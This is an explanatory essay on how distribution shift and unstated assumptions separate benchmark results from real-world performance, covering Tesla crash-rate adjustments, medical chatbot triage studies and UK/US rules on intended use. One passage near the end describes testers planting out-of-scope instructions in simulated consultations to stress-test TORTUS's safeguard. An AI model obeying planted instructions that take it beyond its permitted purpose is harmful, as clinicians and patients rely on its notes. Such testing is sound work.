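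In label shift, the base rate changes but the cases within each group look the same, as when strep becomes more common in winter but no harder to recognize. Sensitivity and specificity then stay the same, so Bayes' rule is enough to account for the new base rate.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to each input doesn't. For example, a clinic may start to see more early cases, or parents may start to send photographs of their children's throats. Reweighting by stratum can correct for the early cases if the test included enough of them, but not for the photographs if the test contained only text.

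In concept shift, the right answer to the same question changes. Suppose the bacteria behind an infection become resistant to the usual antibiotic in one region. A chatbot that still recommends that drug gives the answer that was correct on last year's test, so reweighting last year's scores won't reveal the problem. Someone has to write a new answer key and grade the model again.

Missing information can make covariate shift look like concept shift. "Sore throat and fever" is more likely to mean strep in a six-year-old than in an adult. If the user population gets older and the record doesn't include age, the right answer to the same words appears to have changed. A tester who has the ages can reweight the results by age.

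A developer can detect many changes in inputs by reading what users write. Detecting a change in the right answer requires up-to-date medical knowledge or information about what happened to the patients, which chatbot makers usually lack. Nguyen and colleagues report that the World Health Organization recommends a short local study on routine patients to check tuberculosis software, and they call for another check after substantial software updates. A local study takes more work than reweighting an old test, but it covers all three kinds of change because it measures the current software on current patients.

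### Crash rates on highways and city streets

Driver assistance raises the same problem, with miles instead of patients and road types instead of illnesses. Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. In 2018 Tesla began publishing quarterly figures for the average distance between crashes with Autopilot on and off, but did not break them down by road type. An MIT study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, compared with 30% of manually driven miles.

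Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, reweighted Tesla's figures. In a large US study of everyday driving, cars crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them. Goodall assumed that the same ratio held for Teslas, with or without Autopilot. This made it possible to split each of Tesla's averages into a freeway rate and a rate for other roads, and then recombine them with 28% of miles on freeways, as in the US study. For the first quarter of 2021, the adjustment raised Autopilot's rate from 23.9 to 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles, but raised the rate for manual driving only from 48.8 to 49.5. Over 11 quarters, Autopilot's crash rate was on average 43% lower before the adjustment and 10% lower after it. In two of those quarters, its adjusted rate was higher than that of manual driving. (Tesla revised its past reports in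 January 2022, according to Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla’s Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, so the 43% describes the figures as first published.)

Goodall also adjusted for age, because Tesla owners are concentrated between 50 and 70 and include few of the youngest drivers, who crash most. This raised the reported crash rates by about 11% both with and without Autopilot, so the adjustment matters mainly for comparing Teslas with other cars. Goodall could not make that comparison directly, because Tesla's definition of a crash was too unclear to match with national data.

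Tesla's newer figures do separate road types. *Article 39*, a dashboard that supports the company's application for European approval, covers Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a more capable system that still requires an attentive driver. Its North American figures for January to October 2025 compare FSD with manual driving in Teslas that have features such as automatic emergency braking.

| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million FSD miles | Major collisions per million manual miles |
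|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector (busy town streets) | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |

Across all roads, FSD's rate of major collisions is 61% lower than manual driving's. Reweighting FSD's rates to match the mix of roads in manual driving reduces the difference to 48%. This adjustment is much smaller than Goodall's, mainly because people use FSD on all kinds of road. It is also more reliable, because it uses FSD's measured rate on each road type instead of a ratio taken from other drivers.

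The borrowed ratio strongly affected Goodall's result, because roads other than freeways accounted for only 7% of Autopilot's miles but 72% of the weight. In Tesla's 2025 data, manually driven cars had about 3.5 times as many major collisions per mile off highways as on them. With that ratio, Goodall's calculation would give Autopilot a crash rate about a third higher than that of manual driving. But in the US study, crashes that set off an airbag, which are close to what Tesla counted, were about equally common on both kinds of road. Using that ratio would leave Autopilot with a 47% advantage, but the ratio is based on only about nine crashes. The 10% figure is therefore much more useful as evidence that road type could explain most of the original difference than as an estimate of how safe Autopilot was.

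FSD miles and manual miles differ in more than road type. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet figures don't control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If drivers switch FSD off in heavy rain, for example, manual driving includes more of the dangerous miles. Some road types also had very little data at first. In early 2024, FSD had one major collision in about 870,000 miles on local access roads, so the 95% interval for its rate ran from 0.03 to 6.38 per million miles.

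More recent European figures, through about September 2026, also separate highways from other roads. The trade newsletter EVWire reports that FSD had 12 collisions in 102.1 million kilometers, and that manually driven Teslas had 4.1 times as many per kilometer. But 64% of FSD's distance was on highways, compared with 45% for manual driving. With the same mix of roads, the ratio falls to about 3.1. The highway result is based on only three FSD collisions, so the ratio there could plausibly range from less than 2 to about 25.

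Comparisons with the average American driver are weaker. Tesla says federal databases don't break down collisions by road type the way it does, so it splits an overall US collision rate using the pattern in its manually driven fleet. This assumes that road type affects other drivers as it affects Tesla owners. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Koopman questions the result because the baseline has 2.97 times as many major collisions per mile off highways as on them, while government figures show fatality rates 1.92 times higher for rural driving than for urban. Koopman suspects that Tesla may exclude some dangerous rural routes from its highway category. Comparing these figures is only a rough check, since many rural roads are not highways and high-speed crashes are more likely to kill, but outsiders can't confirm or rule out the suspicion without knowing how Tesla classified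 each road.

Public data can be used to calculate a baseline for each road type. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, used police-reported crashes and mileage from Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas to calculate separate crash rates for freeways and surface streets. In June 2026, two US senators wrote to the national road safety regulator asking it to make companies report miles traveled, road type and operating conditions (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

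The mix of roads also changes over time. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical newsletter post, reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. If FSD's collision rate on each kind of road stayed at the 2025 level shown in the table, that change alone would raise its overall rate of major collisions by about 7%.

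## How medical tests of language models compare with ordinary use

Most tests of medical chatbots are further from ordinary use than a crash rate measured on highways, which at least comes from real drivers on real trips. A doctor or a language model writes the case, a researcher submits it, and someone compares the answer with another doctor's opinion. If the chatbot then does worse with the public, the cause may be the mix of patients, the way people ask, what they do with the answer, or an answer key that other doctors would dispute. Reweighting the test results by kind of case helps only with the mix of patients.

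### Difficult cases with no healthy patients

Microsoft built its Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark partly because it was dissatisfied with easier tests, such as multiple-choice exams, which King and Nori say make AI systems look more competent than they are. Microsoft's best system solved 85.5% of the benchmark's 304 cases, which come from the New England Journal of Medicine. The benchmark is harder than the exams, but its mix of cases is even less like what a family doctor sees. The journal chose all the cases because they were difficult and instructive, although a few end in a common disease such as Covid-19 pneumonia. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may not carry over to everyday conditions.

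A test set with no healthy patients hides false alarms, and it also can't show whether a system stops ordering tests when it should. "Nothing is seriously wrong" is never the right answer, so a system isn't penalized for never giving it. In its most accurate configurations, Microsoft's system spent thousands of simulated dollars per case, and every case had something to find. The benchmark can't show how much the system would spend to diagnose a cold.

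The test also uses a language model instead of a patient. This model answers the system's questions in clinical language and makes up a plausible test result if the case file lacks one. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged only eight as potentially problematic, so it is a far more dependable source of facts than, for example, a worried parent.

Microsoft's system clearly beat the unaided doctors, who scored about 20%, but 17 of the 21 doctors were primary care physicians, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. The doctors spent about 12 minutes on each case, and the best of them solved 41%. They were given only the 56 most recent cases, but this probably didn't inflate the AI's advantage, since the AI systems tended to do better on those cases than on the full set.

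### ChatGPT Health and two kinds of emergency

On January 7, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that it says is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how well it handled triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as vital signs and lab results. They entered each of the 60 cases 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had offered an opinion. This produced 960 answers from ChatGPT Health, which then ran on GPT-5 mini in its thinking mode.

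The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each vignette. Three physicians had already set the accepted answers from clinical guidelines, allowing two neighboring levels for half of the vignettes and only one for the rest. These results are for the vignettes with one accepted answer.

| Right answer | Vignettes | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% | 64.8% | – |
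| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% | – | 51.6% |

News outlets reported the result in the last row. In 33 of 64 answers to emergencies, the chatbot told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, an error called undertriage.

The 60 vignettes lean heavily toward serious illness. For 28 of them, the emergency department was the right answer or one of two acceptable answers. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer objected that most consumers ask about less urgent problems and would call an ambulance in a true emergency. The researchers replied that some emergencies will reach a free service that is open all night, and that missing one can be fatal. That is a good reason to run the test, but the researchers also said they had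 no data on real usage.

The 51.6% undertriage rate is calculated only from emergencies, as sensitivity is, so the large share of emergencies doesn't in itself distort it. The choice of emergencies affects it much more. All 64 answers concerned either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The chatbot undertriaged asthma in 28 of 32 answers and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. When Ramaswamy and colleagues then tried four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta), the chatbot sent the patient to the emergency department all 128 times. If all six conditions count equally, the undertriage rate is 17%.

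The 64 trials also amount to fewer than 64 independent tests. Another reviewer pointed out that the 16 variations of each vignette rarely changed the triage level, so the researchers had not really run 960 separate tests of the product. For emergencies, they had tested it on four vignettes about two conditions, plus the textbook cases.

The study therefore can't provide an undertriage rate for ordinary users. That would require knowing which emergencies people describe to the chatbot, how often, and how it handles each one. The study does show that in January 2026 the product recognized dramatic emergencies but often missed an emergency whose danger lay in how the illness was developing. A developer can act on that finding without knowing the overall rate.

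The overtriage figure of 64.8% also averages two very different situations. Among cases that needed only monitoring at home, the chatbot was too cautious in 34% when the message included clinical findings and in 95% when it did not. One of these cases is a 24-year-old with a slight fever and a three-day sore throat. When the message included a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count, the chatbot recommended staying at home all 16 times. When the message described only the symptoms, the chatbot recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 answers, and some of those answers mentioned checking for strep.

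The 95% figure looks closer to ordinary use than the 65% figure, because people at home seldom have a lab report. However, the physicians removed the test results that supported the right answer but kept that answer. A strep check may be overcautious for this patient, but it is less clearly a mistake without the negative test. Another of the four "monitor at home" scenarios described a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, and it is hard to count suggesting a doctor's visit for that as a failure.

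Some details that few testers would think to record had large effects, which a tester who sorted messages by diagnosis and severity would miss. In one scenario, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. A crisis helpline banner appeared in all 16 variants that described only symptoms, but in none of those that also included normal lab results. In another scenario with suicidal thoughts, the lab results made the banner more common. In borderline cases, the advice changed 13% of the time with an opinion from a friend or relative and 3% of the time without one.

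### OpenAI's objection and a replication with other models

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design did not match how health conversations usually unfold and was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". OpenAI also said it continuously updates the model, according to Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors. If so, the January figures may be for a version that is no longer in use.

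Ramaswamy and colleagues argue in the article that the chatbot is unlikely to do better with the incomplete messages consumers send if it misses half of emergencies when the information is clean. They were more cautious with the reviewers, writing that the direction and size of any difference would need testing on natural messages. Their own data support this caution. Removing the clinical findings greatly increased overtriage and, if anything, slightly reduced undertriage of emergencies, from 56% to 47%, so a vaguer message may make the chatbot more careful.

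Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested the objection about format in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they ran the same 60 vignettes through six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied whether the message used the original clinical wording or a patient's wording, and whether the model replied with one of the four letters or in its own words. Two language models then converted the free-text replies into letters.

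| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Undertriage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

OpenAI was right that the format matters. Undertriage ranged from 17% to 50% on cases with the same clinical facts. But the results don't support the further suggestion that requiring a letter answer makes models look worse than they are, since undertriage was lower with that format. An earlier version of the paper argued that format, not capability, drives triage failure. In its asthma scenario, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. The effect reversed on the original vignettes, and the researchers narrowed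 their claim.

The free-text replies were also better than a 50% failure rate suggests. A typical reply to the ketoacidosis case without lab results told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, to be seen today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The two scoring models often recorded this advice as "within 24–48 hours". About 60% of all free-text replies depended on something the patient had not yet said or measured. In real use the patient could answer, but the test ended after one message. Each format also produced a new reply, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues can't separate changes in the advice from changes in its scoring.

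To keep the comparison with the original study fair, the researchers used only its basic version of each vignette, without the added details. On those, ChatGPT Health gave an acceptable answer 80.0% of the time and recommended less urgent care than needed in one of the four emergencies. The other six models performed about the same.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the right answer for the asthma patient. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care in the cases the chatbot undertriaged. The physician who audited the replication disagreed about the asthma case, in which the patient can still speak in full sentences after four uses of an inhaler. The inhaler brought no relief according to a table in the article, but partial relief according to the supplement. If "within 24–48 hours" were an acceptable answer for this patient, 5 of the same 64 answers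 (8%) would be undertriage. One physician's dissent doesn't overturn the judgment of three who worked from guidelines, but a headline figure that falls from 52% to 8% when one label changes is a weak basis for a claim about emergencies in general.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found a very different pattern in a larger test, which used 112 psychiatric vignettes split equally among four levels of urgency. The chatbots undertriaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, 95% interval 1.8% to 15.9%), and 97% of all their wrong answers were too urgent. Emergencies can't be overtriaged, and they made up a quarter of the vignettes, so a more ordinary mix with fewer emergencies would probably lead to an even larger share of needlessly urgent advice.

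Newer models were not reliably better in that test. In four comparisons between an older and a newer chatbot from the same family, the change in overall accuracy ranged from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 25. A language model wrote the messages, and they were longer and more complete than most people would write in a crisis. Their median length was 564 words, and they were meant to contain every fact needed for the decision.

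### Real patients in emergency departments

Hospital records provide a more natural mix of cases. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, between June 2024 and July 2025, without selecting for difficulty or diagnosis. Each model received a short summary of the patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs, and assigned one of the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index, a standard triage scale. They compared the results with the levels that 25 emergency physicians had assigned during the visits.

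The paper's abstract gives the best agreement as 61.7%, but the highest figure in its results table is 59.4%, for DeepSeek v3.1. The other models ranged from 34% to 48%, with GPT-5 at about 40% in both of its modes. Nedos and colleagues left out answers in an invalid format, which removed nearly 10% of DeepSeek's cases. Counting those as wrong would lower its score to about 54%. All seven models date from 2025. The tests of early-2026 models described above used written vignettes, so their scores can't show whether newer models would do better on these patients.

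The drop from 85.5% on Microsoft's benchmark to about 60% in Thessaloniki can't be attributed to the move to ordinary patients, because the tasks, models and standards of correctness also differ. Microsoft checked diagnoses against published findings, while the Greek study measured agreement with a physician's judgment of urgency. The physicians saw the patients in person, while the models had only a few lines of text. The researchers did not follow up with the patients, so the data don't show who was right when a model and a physician disagreed.

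Doctors also disagree with one another. When clinicians rated the psychiatric vignettes for Weilnhammer and colleagues, two of them chose the same level 63% of the time on average. The scale and patients differed from those in Thessaloniki, so the figure doesn't transfer directly. But it suggests that 100% is the wrong ceiling, and that a second physician reading the same summaries would also have shown some of the 40-point shortfall.

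The Greek patients also differ from chatbot users because everyone in the sample had already decided to go to the hospital. A parent using a chatbot at night to decide whether to go belongs to a larger and probably healthier group.

In *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested models on something closer to a conversation, using transcripts of 1,057 real exchanges between patients and triage nurses at three South Korean hospitals. With a simple prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate at separating urgent patients from less urgent ones, at 73.8%. But 72% of the patients were urgent, so a program that always answered "urgent" would have scored 72%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 72%, and it labeled most patients urgent. It correctly classified 91% of the urgent patients but only 23% of the others.

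That sample leaves out the most critical patients, because asking for their consent could have delayed treatment. The answer key, which came from nurses' decisions, also leans toward underrating urgency. Senior physicians rechecked 50 of the decisions and agreed with 46. In the other four, they thought the nurse had rated the patient's urgency too low. Some of the models' apparent overtriage may therefore have been correct. A nurse also asked the questions, so the models never had to work out what to ask.

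### When people use the model themselves

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured what happens when a member of the public takes the place of the nurse or researcher. Physicians wrote the medical scenarios. In one part of the study, the models received each scenario directly. In the other, participants discussed it with a model and then decided what was wrong and what kind of care to seek. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024.

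*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) reports that models on their own identified the medical condition 95% of the time, but participants using them did so only 34% of the time. The models chose the correct care 56% of the time, compared with 44% for participants using them. Participants with a model did no better than those without one.

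The scenarios were the same in both parts, so differences between cases explain none of that loss. It arose from the interaction between the model and the person using it. The public would surely also bring different illnesses, and that separate effect could raise or lower the score. The loss was much smaller for the choice of care, which is the immediate decision for the parent of a sick child, although the models were right only slightly more than half the time to begin with.

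Language models don't always help professional users either. Raman and colleagues describe a 2026 field study by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria received advice from language models. The advice led the workers to rethink their diagnoses and the tests they ordered, and notes written with the model's help got more favorable ratings. But the workers became no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them. Differences in the mix of cases can't explain the gap between the ratings and the testing results, because both came from the same setting. If the researchers had looked only at the ratings, they would have reached a much more favorable conclusion.

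Raman and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Tiller and colleagues as evidence of a gap between tests and practice. Tiller and colleagues audited the accuracy, references and readability of chatbots' answers to medical questions, so their study is useful evidence about the quality of the answers, but it can't show what people do with them.

### The argument about unstated assumptions

Raman and colleagues argued in May 2026 that such gaps don't come mainly from badly made benchmarks. Every benchmark rests on assumptions about how people will use the model, which its makers seldom state. The researchers divide these assumptions into two kinds. A *task assumption* concerns the conversation, for example that users write as doctors do or ask everything in one message. A developer can check it by comparing test conversations with real ones. An *outcome assumption* concerns what happens beyond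 the conversation, for example that the user follows the advice. Checking it requires data on people's decisions or health, which no benchmark contains, however well designed.

They treat the difference between performance in use and performance on the benchmark as a sum, with one term for each assumption that fails:

performance in use − benchmark performance = Γ₁ + Γ₂ + … + Γₙ

To estimate the terms, they relaxed the assumptions in Bean and colleagues' study one at a time. The models scored 95% on the doctors' descriptions and 83% on single messages that users had written, a loss of 12 points. In conversations of several turns they scored 64%, a loss of another 19. The participants' own answers were right 34% of the time, a further loss of 30. By this estimate, task assumptions account for 31 of the 61 points lost and outcome assumptions for the other 30, so even a perfect benchmark of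 realistic conversations would have revealed only about half of the loss.

The split is approximate, because the size of each step depends on the order in which the assumptions are relaxed, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge. The last 30 points are the remainder, not a separate measurement, so they include any error in the earlier steps. The figures also come from one study of older models. The practical distinction still seems likely to last. If a model fails to draw out the important symptom, its developer can find that in transcripts and train the model to ask. But if the model gives the right answer and the user leaves with the wrong one, the transcript may look fine.

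The same method can be applied to the emergency undertriage rate of ChatGPT Health, although nobody has run all the experiments it would need.

| What the test assumes | Kind of assumption | Evidence on how much it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma and ketoacidosis represent the emergencies people describe | Task | 52% becomes 17% if four textbook emergencies count equally |
| Clinical wording can stand in for a patient's | Task | In six other models, 17% became 21% with letter answers, and 35% became 50% with free text |
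| A letter can stand in for a full reply | Task | In the same models, 17% became 35% with clinical wording, and 21% became 50% with a patient's |
| One message is enough | Task | Unmeasured, but most free-text replies depended on further information |
| The answer key is right | Outcome | 52% becomes 8% if the asthma patient can wait a day or two |
| The user does what the chatbot advises | Outcome | Unmeasured |

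The changes can't be added together, because some come from different models and several overlap. The choice of emergencies and the disputed label probably made the product look worse than it was, while the letter format may have made it look better. The table therefore doesn't show whether the true rate for the public is above or below 52%.

The answer key doesn't fit neatly into the framework. It counts as an outcome assumption because only what happened to similar patients could show how dangerous the delay is. But a developer could learn a good deal by asking 20 more emergency physicians to label the asthma case, without needing data on conversations or outcomes. Raman and colleagues accept that some assumptions fall between their two kinds.

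They propose that the makers of a benchmark publish its assumptions on a short form called a BenchmarkCard, and that anyone planning to use a model check the form against their own setting. Developers would test the task assumptions first, because a few samples of real conversations may be enough, and save expensive trials for the outcome assumptions that matter most. Nobody has yet shown that the cards improve decisions, but testing in this order still makes sense for ChatGPT Health. OpenAI could use its own conversations to learn which emergencies people describe and how, but it would have to ask whether the person with asthma went to the hospital.

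## Intended use and the evidence that fixes it

OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment matters legally, because the same program can be a regulated medical device or an ordinary app depending on how its maker intends people to use it. But a product's design, its advertising and how customers are known to use it can also be evidence that the maker intends a different use, and the UK and US definitions differ on how much this evidence counts.

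### What intended use decides

The UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices, the MHRA, held a workshop on the subject in February 2026. In the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, intended purpose means the maker's official claims about what a device does, who uses it, in what clinical context, and how its output should influence a decision. The maker of a sore-throat chatbot might write:

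> This product helps parents decide how soon a child needs a doctor. It is for children aged 5 to 15 who are at home and have had a sore throat for less than a week. It asks about symptoms and recommends home care, a doctor's visit or emergency care. The parent makes the decision.

An intended use statement covers the function, the users, the patients, the setting and the influence on a decision. A statement such as "Answers your health questions" covers little more than the function. The missing details matter because regulators use the statement to settle several other questions.

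| Question | How intended use affects the answer | Sore-throat example |
|---|---|---|
| Is the product a medical device? | It is one if its maker intends a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment | The chatbot above probably is, but a guide to healthy eating probably isn't |
| What is its risk class? | UK classes run from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III, and software that allows direct diagnosis raises the stakes | Naming the illness is riskier than storing a list of symptoms |
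| What evidence does it need? | The maker has to show that the device is safe and works for the stated purpose | Tests on children aged 5 to 15, with parents describing the symptoms |
| Does an update need a new assessment? | It may if the update adds diagnostic claims, influences decisions more strongly or gives the software more autonomy | Recommending an antibiotic |

A modest statement of intended purpose therefore brings lighter rules and may also escape scrutiny. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), makers of Class I devices in the UK can certify their own products, and experts who advised the regulator noted that nobody verifies the intended purpose when such a device enters the market. The experts suggested publishing the statements, which would at least let outsiders compare them with the products.

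### Whose intent counts

Under the UK definition, a product's purpose comes from its labeling, instructions and promotional material, all of which the maker writes. The US rule, in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, instead refers to the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the label. In one trial, the judge told the jury to ask what a reasonable person would conclude from all the relevant information.

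| Evidence | UK definition | US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and instructions | Counts | Counts |
| Advertising | Counts | Counts |
| Design or composition | Not listed | Counts |
| Known use for an unlabeled purpose | Not listed | Counts, with an exception for use by healthcare providers |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) amended its rule on intended use after a long dispute. Some commenters wanted only promotional claims to count as evidence of intended use. Others feared that treating design as evidence would discourage companies from making products with several uses. The FDA rejected both arguments in the Federal Register's *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”* (2021). It quoted four dissenting Supreme Court justices in a tobacco case, who had pointed out that the law uses the word "intended", not "claimed". The majority in that case left the question open, but the FDA could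 cite many lower-court decisions on its side.

In one case, a shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic marijuana as incense and bath salts labeled "not for human consumption". A jury convicted the defendants, who knew that customers took the products as drugs. In another, a maker of latex gloves denied that the gloves were for medical procedures, although its only customer, the US government, bought them solely for medical use. A seller's claims matter most when a product has no obvious medical effect. Honey, for example, legally becomes a drug if the seller calls it a cure. A substance that plainly acts on the body is still a drug even if the seller makes no claims about it.

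Most of these sellers were hiding an obvious purpose, and the cases show that a disclaimer can't outweigh clear evidence of a medical purpose. The cases are much less helpful when the evidence is a general ability to answer questions. A chatbot maker that says "not for diagnosis" may well mean it, and its product has many other uses.

One commenter suggested that the FDA deal with risky unlabeled uses after release, by collecting evidence and perhaps describing the risks on the label. The FDA declined, saying that remedies after release don't stop people from being harmed in the first place. As an example, it described an importer that sold a cough-suppressant ingredient for recreational use. Five of the importer's customers died in the four months it operated.

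A product's design can support its label or contradict it. If a stent is sized for a use other than the stated one, its size is evidence that the maker intends that other use. If a company locks a software function, users can't reach it, which makes the product's limited purpose believable. The FDA may then leave that function out of its premarket review, but the company must get any required authorization before unlocking it.

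The most contested question was whether a manufacturer that knows doctors use its device for an unapproved purpose therefore intends that use. A 2017 version of the rule never took effect. It "set off a firestorm", according to *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021), an FDA Law Blog post by industry-side lawyers. Under the 2021 rule, knowing that healthcare providers use a device in an unapproved way isn't enough on its own to establish that the manufacturer intends that use. The lawyers called the result "a modest improvement".

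That protection applies only when healthcare providers use devices already lawfully on the market for some medical use, so it doesn't cover use by a parent. Microsoft knows from its own study that people ask Copilot about symptoms. The wording of the US rule would allow the FDA to treat that knowledge as evidence of intent, but doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

An unstated intended use also creates a labeling problem, because a maker can hardly provide directions for a use that it denies. The eCFR's *Medical devices; adequate directions for use* defines adequate directions as those that let a layperson use a device safely for its intended purposes.

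### TORTUS and the drafting of clinical notes

The February workshop applied these ideas to two products built on large language models. It was part of the AI Airlock, a program in which the MHRA and companies examine how existing rules work for new products. Delegates came from industry, the National Health Service, universities and elsewhere, and included patient representatives. The MHRA published the delegates' views with a notice that they are not MHRA policy.

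TORTUS transcribes a consultation and drafts the clinical note and any referral letters. A clinician must review each draft before it goes into the patient's record. The company self-certified the product as a Class I device. Its statement of intended purpose, printed in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), limits the users to healthcare professionals and rules out using it to replace their decisions on diagnosis or treatment. A note that the next doctor relies on also has a clinical purpose, and the statement says that the notes are for use in delivering care, yet it calls the software "purely to support administrative purposes".

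TORTUS could begin to support diagnosis through a new feature, such as suggesting diagnostic codes, recommending treatment from guidelines or ordering tests. Delegates did not agree on exactly where documentation ends and decision support begins. The company's own part of the report concentrates instead on the possibility that the language model writes something nobody said and a doctor acts on it.

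To measure this, TORTUS split each draft into short pieces and looked for any that neither the transcript nor the clinician's added context supported. It used another language model to classify whether each unsupported piece could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or some other clinical decision. If any piece could, the note counted as having drifted from its intended purpose. In real consultations, 39% of drafts drifted with both of the company's safeguards off and 20% with both on. TORTUS tested the settings in the background, so the drafts made without safeguards did not go into patients' records.

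The 39% is easy to misread because, on average, only 2.9% of the pieces in a note had drifted. If pieces drifted independently at that rate, a note of 17 pieces would have a 39% chance of containing at least one that had drifted, and a longer note would have a higher chance. Some of the errors were also not diagnoses. In simulated consultations, one flagged note contained advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the clinician had not given. Another stated that the patient had no known exposure to asbestos. That could mislead a doctor about lung disease, but a human secretary could make the same mistake without practicing medicine.

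The measure can also miss a change of purpose. If TORTUS added a feature that moved the symptoms most suggestive of cancer to the top of each note, the software would be steering the diagnosis. But the transcript might still support every statement, in which case the drift score would be zero. The score is more useful for finding dangerous errors than for deciding what the product is for.

The case study report separates the two problems similarly. It treats invented content as a safety risk for the maker to control, while deliberate prioritizing or decision support may extend the intended purpose and raise the risk class. The hard case is a fault that the maker has measured and still tolerates. TORTUS knows that about one draft in five may contain something unsupported that could affect care, even with its safeguards on. That knowledge could at least be relevant to intent under the US approach.

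One of the two safeguards blocks instructions that would take the software outside its purpose, such as a request for a likely diagnosis. It reduced drift from that purpose in simulated consultations, where testers had planted such instructions, but had no significant effect in real ones, where clinicians rarely gave them. The other safeguard removes unsupported statements, and it worked in both settings. With it on, about 99% of the pieces in real notes had support. Delegates worried that accuracy this high could lead clinicians to stop checking the drafts, although the software's low risk class is based on the assumption that a professional remains in charge.

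### Numan and the explanation of blood tests

Numan sells online healthcare, including a weight-loss program with medication. The AI coach in its app, Nu, advises patients on food, exercise and habits. Numan treats Nu as a wellness product, so it is not registered as a medical device. The company wanted to know what would happen if Nu also explained blood test results.

Delegates considered four versions of Nu. The first offered general advice. The second used data on sleep, diet and activity, the third added blood results that a clinician had reviewed, and the fourth remembered a patient's history and tailored its answers over time. Delegates were comfortable with general advice but much less comfortable when Nu interpreted a particular person's blood result, especially in combination with that person's medical history.

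For example, "your iron is low" describes a number, while "you have iron deficiency" names a condition. But if Nu follows the first statement with advice to take iron supplements, the patient may do the same thing in either case. If the software also stores each iron result and comments on the trend, it is hard to distinguish from software that monitors a disease.

Context can turn ordinary advice into medical advice. Delegates considered a recommendation to walk 10,000 steps a day a lifestyle tip for most people, but thought it could be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication. They found no precise point at which explaining a blood test makes Nu a medical device. The later versions of Nu were hypothetical, and technical problems prevented a live demonstration, so delegates had only descriptions to judge.

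They were more confident about wording, perhaps too much so. They thought that "You have this disease" would probably make a product a medical device but that "You may have this disease" would not, because the second leaves the decision to the user. The workshop report notes that, for devices aimed at the public, an indicative diagnosis may be enough to count as direct diagnosis. A language model can easily add "may" to every answer, and a parent who reads "your child may have meningitis" will probably go to the hospital anyway.

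### Disclaimers, guardrails and unregulated chatbots

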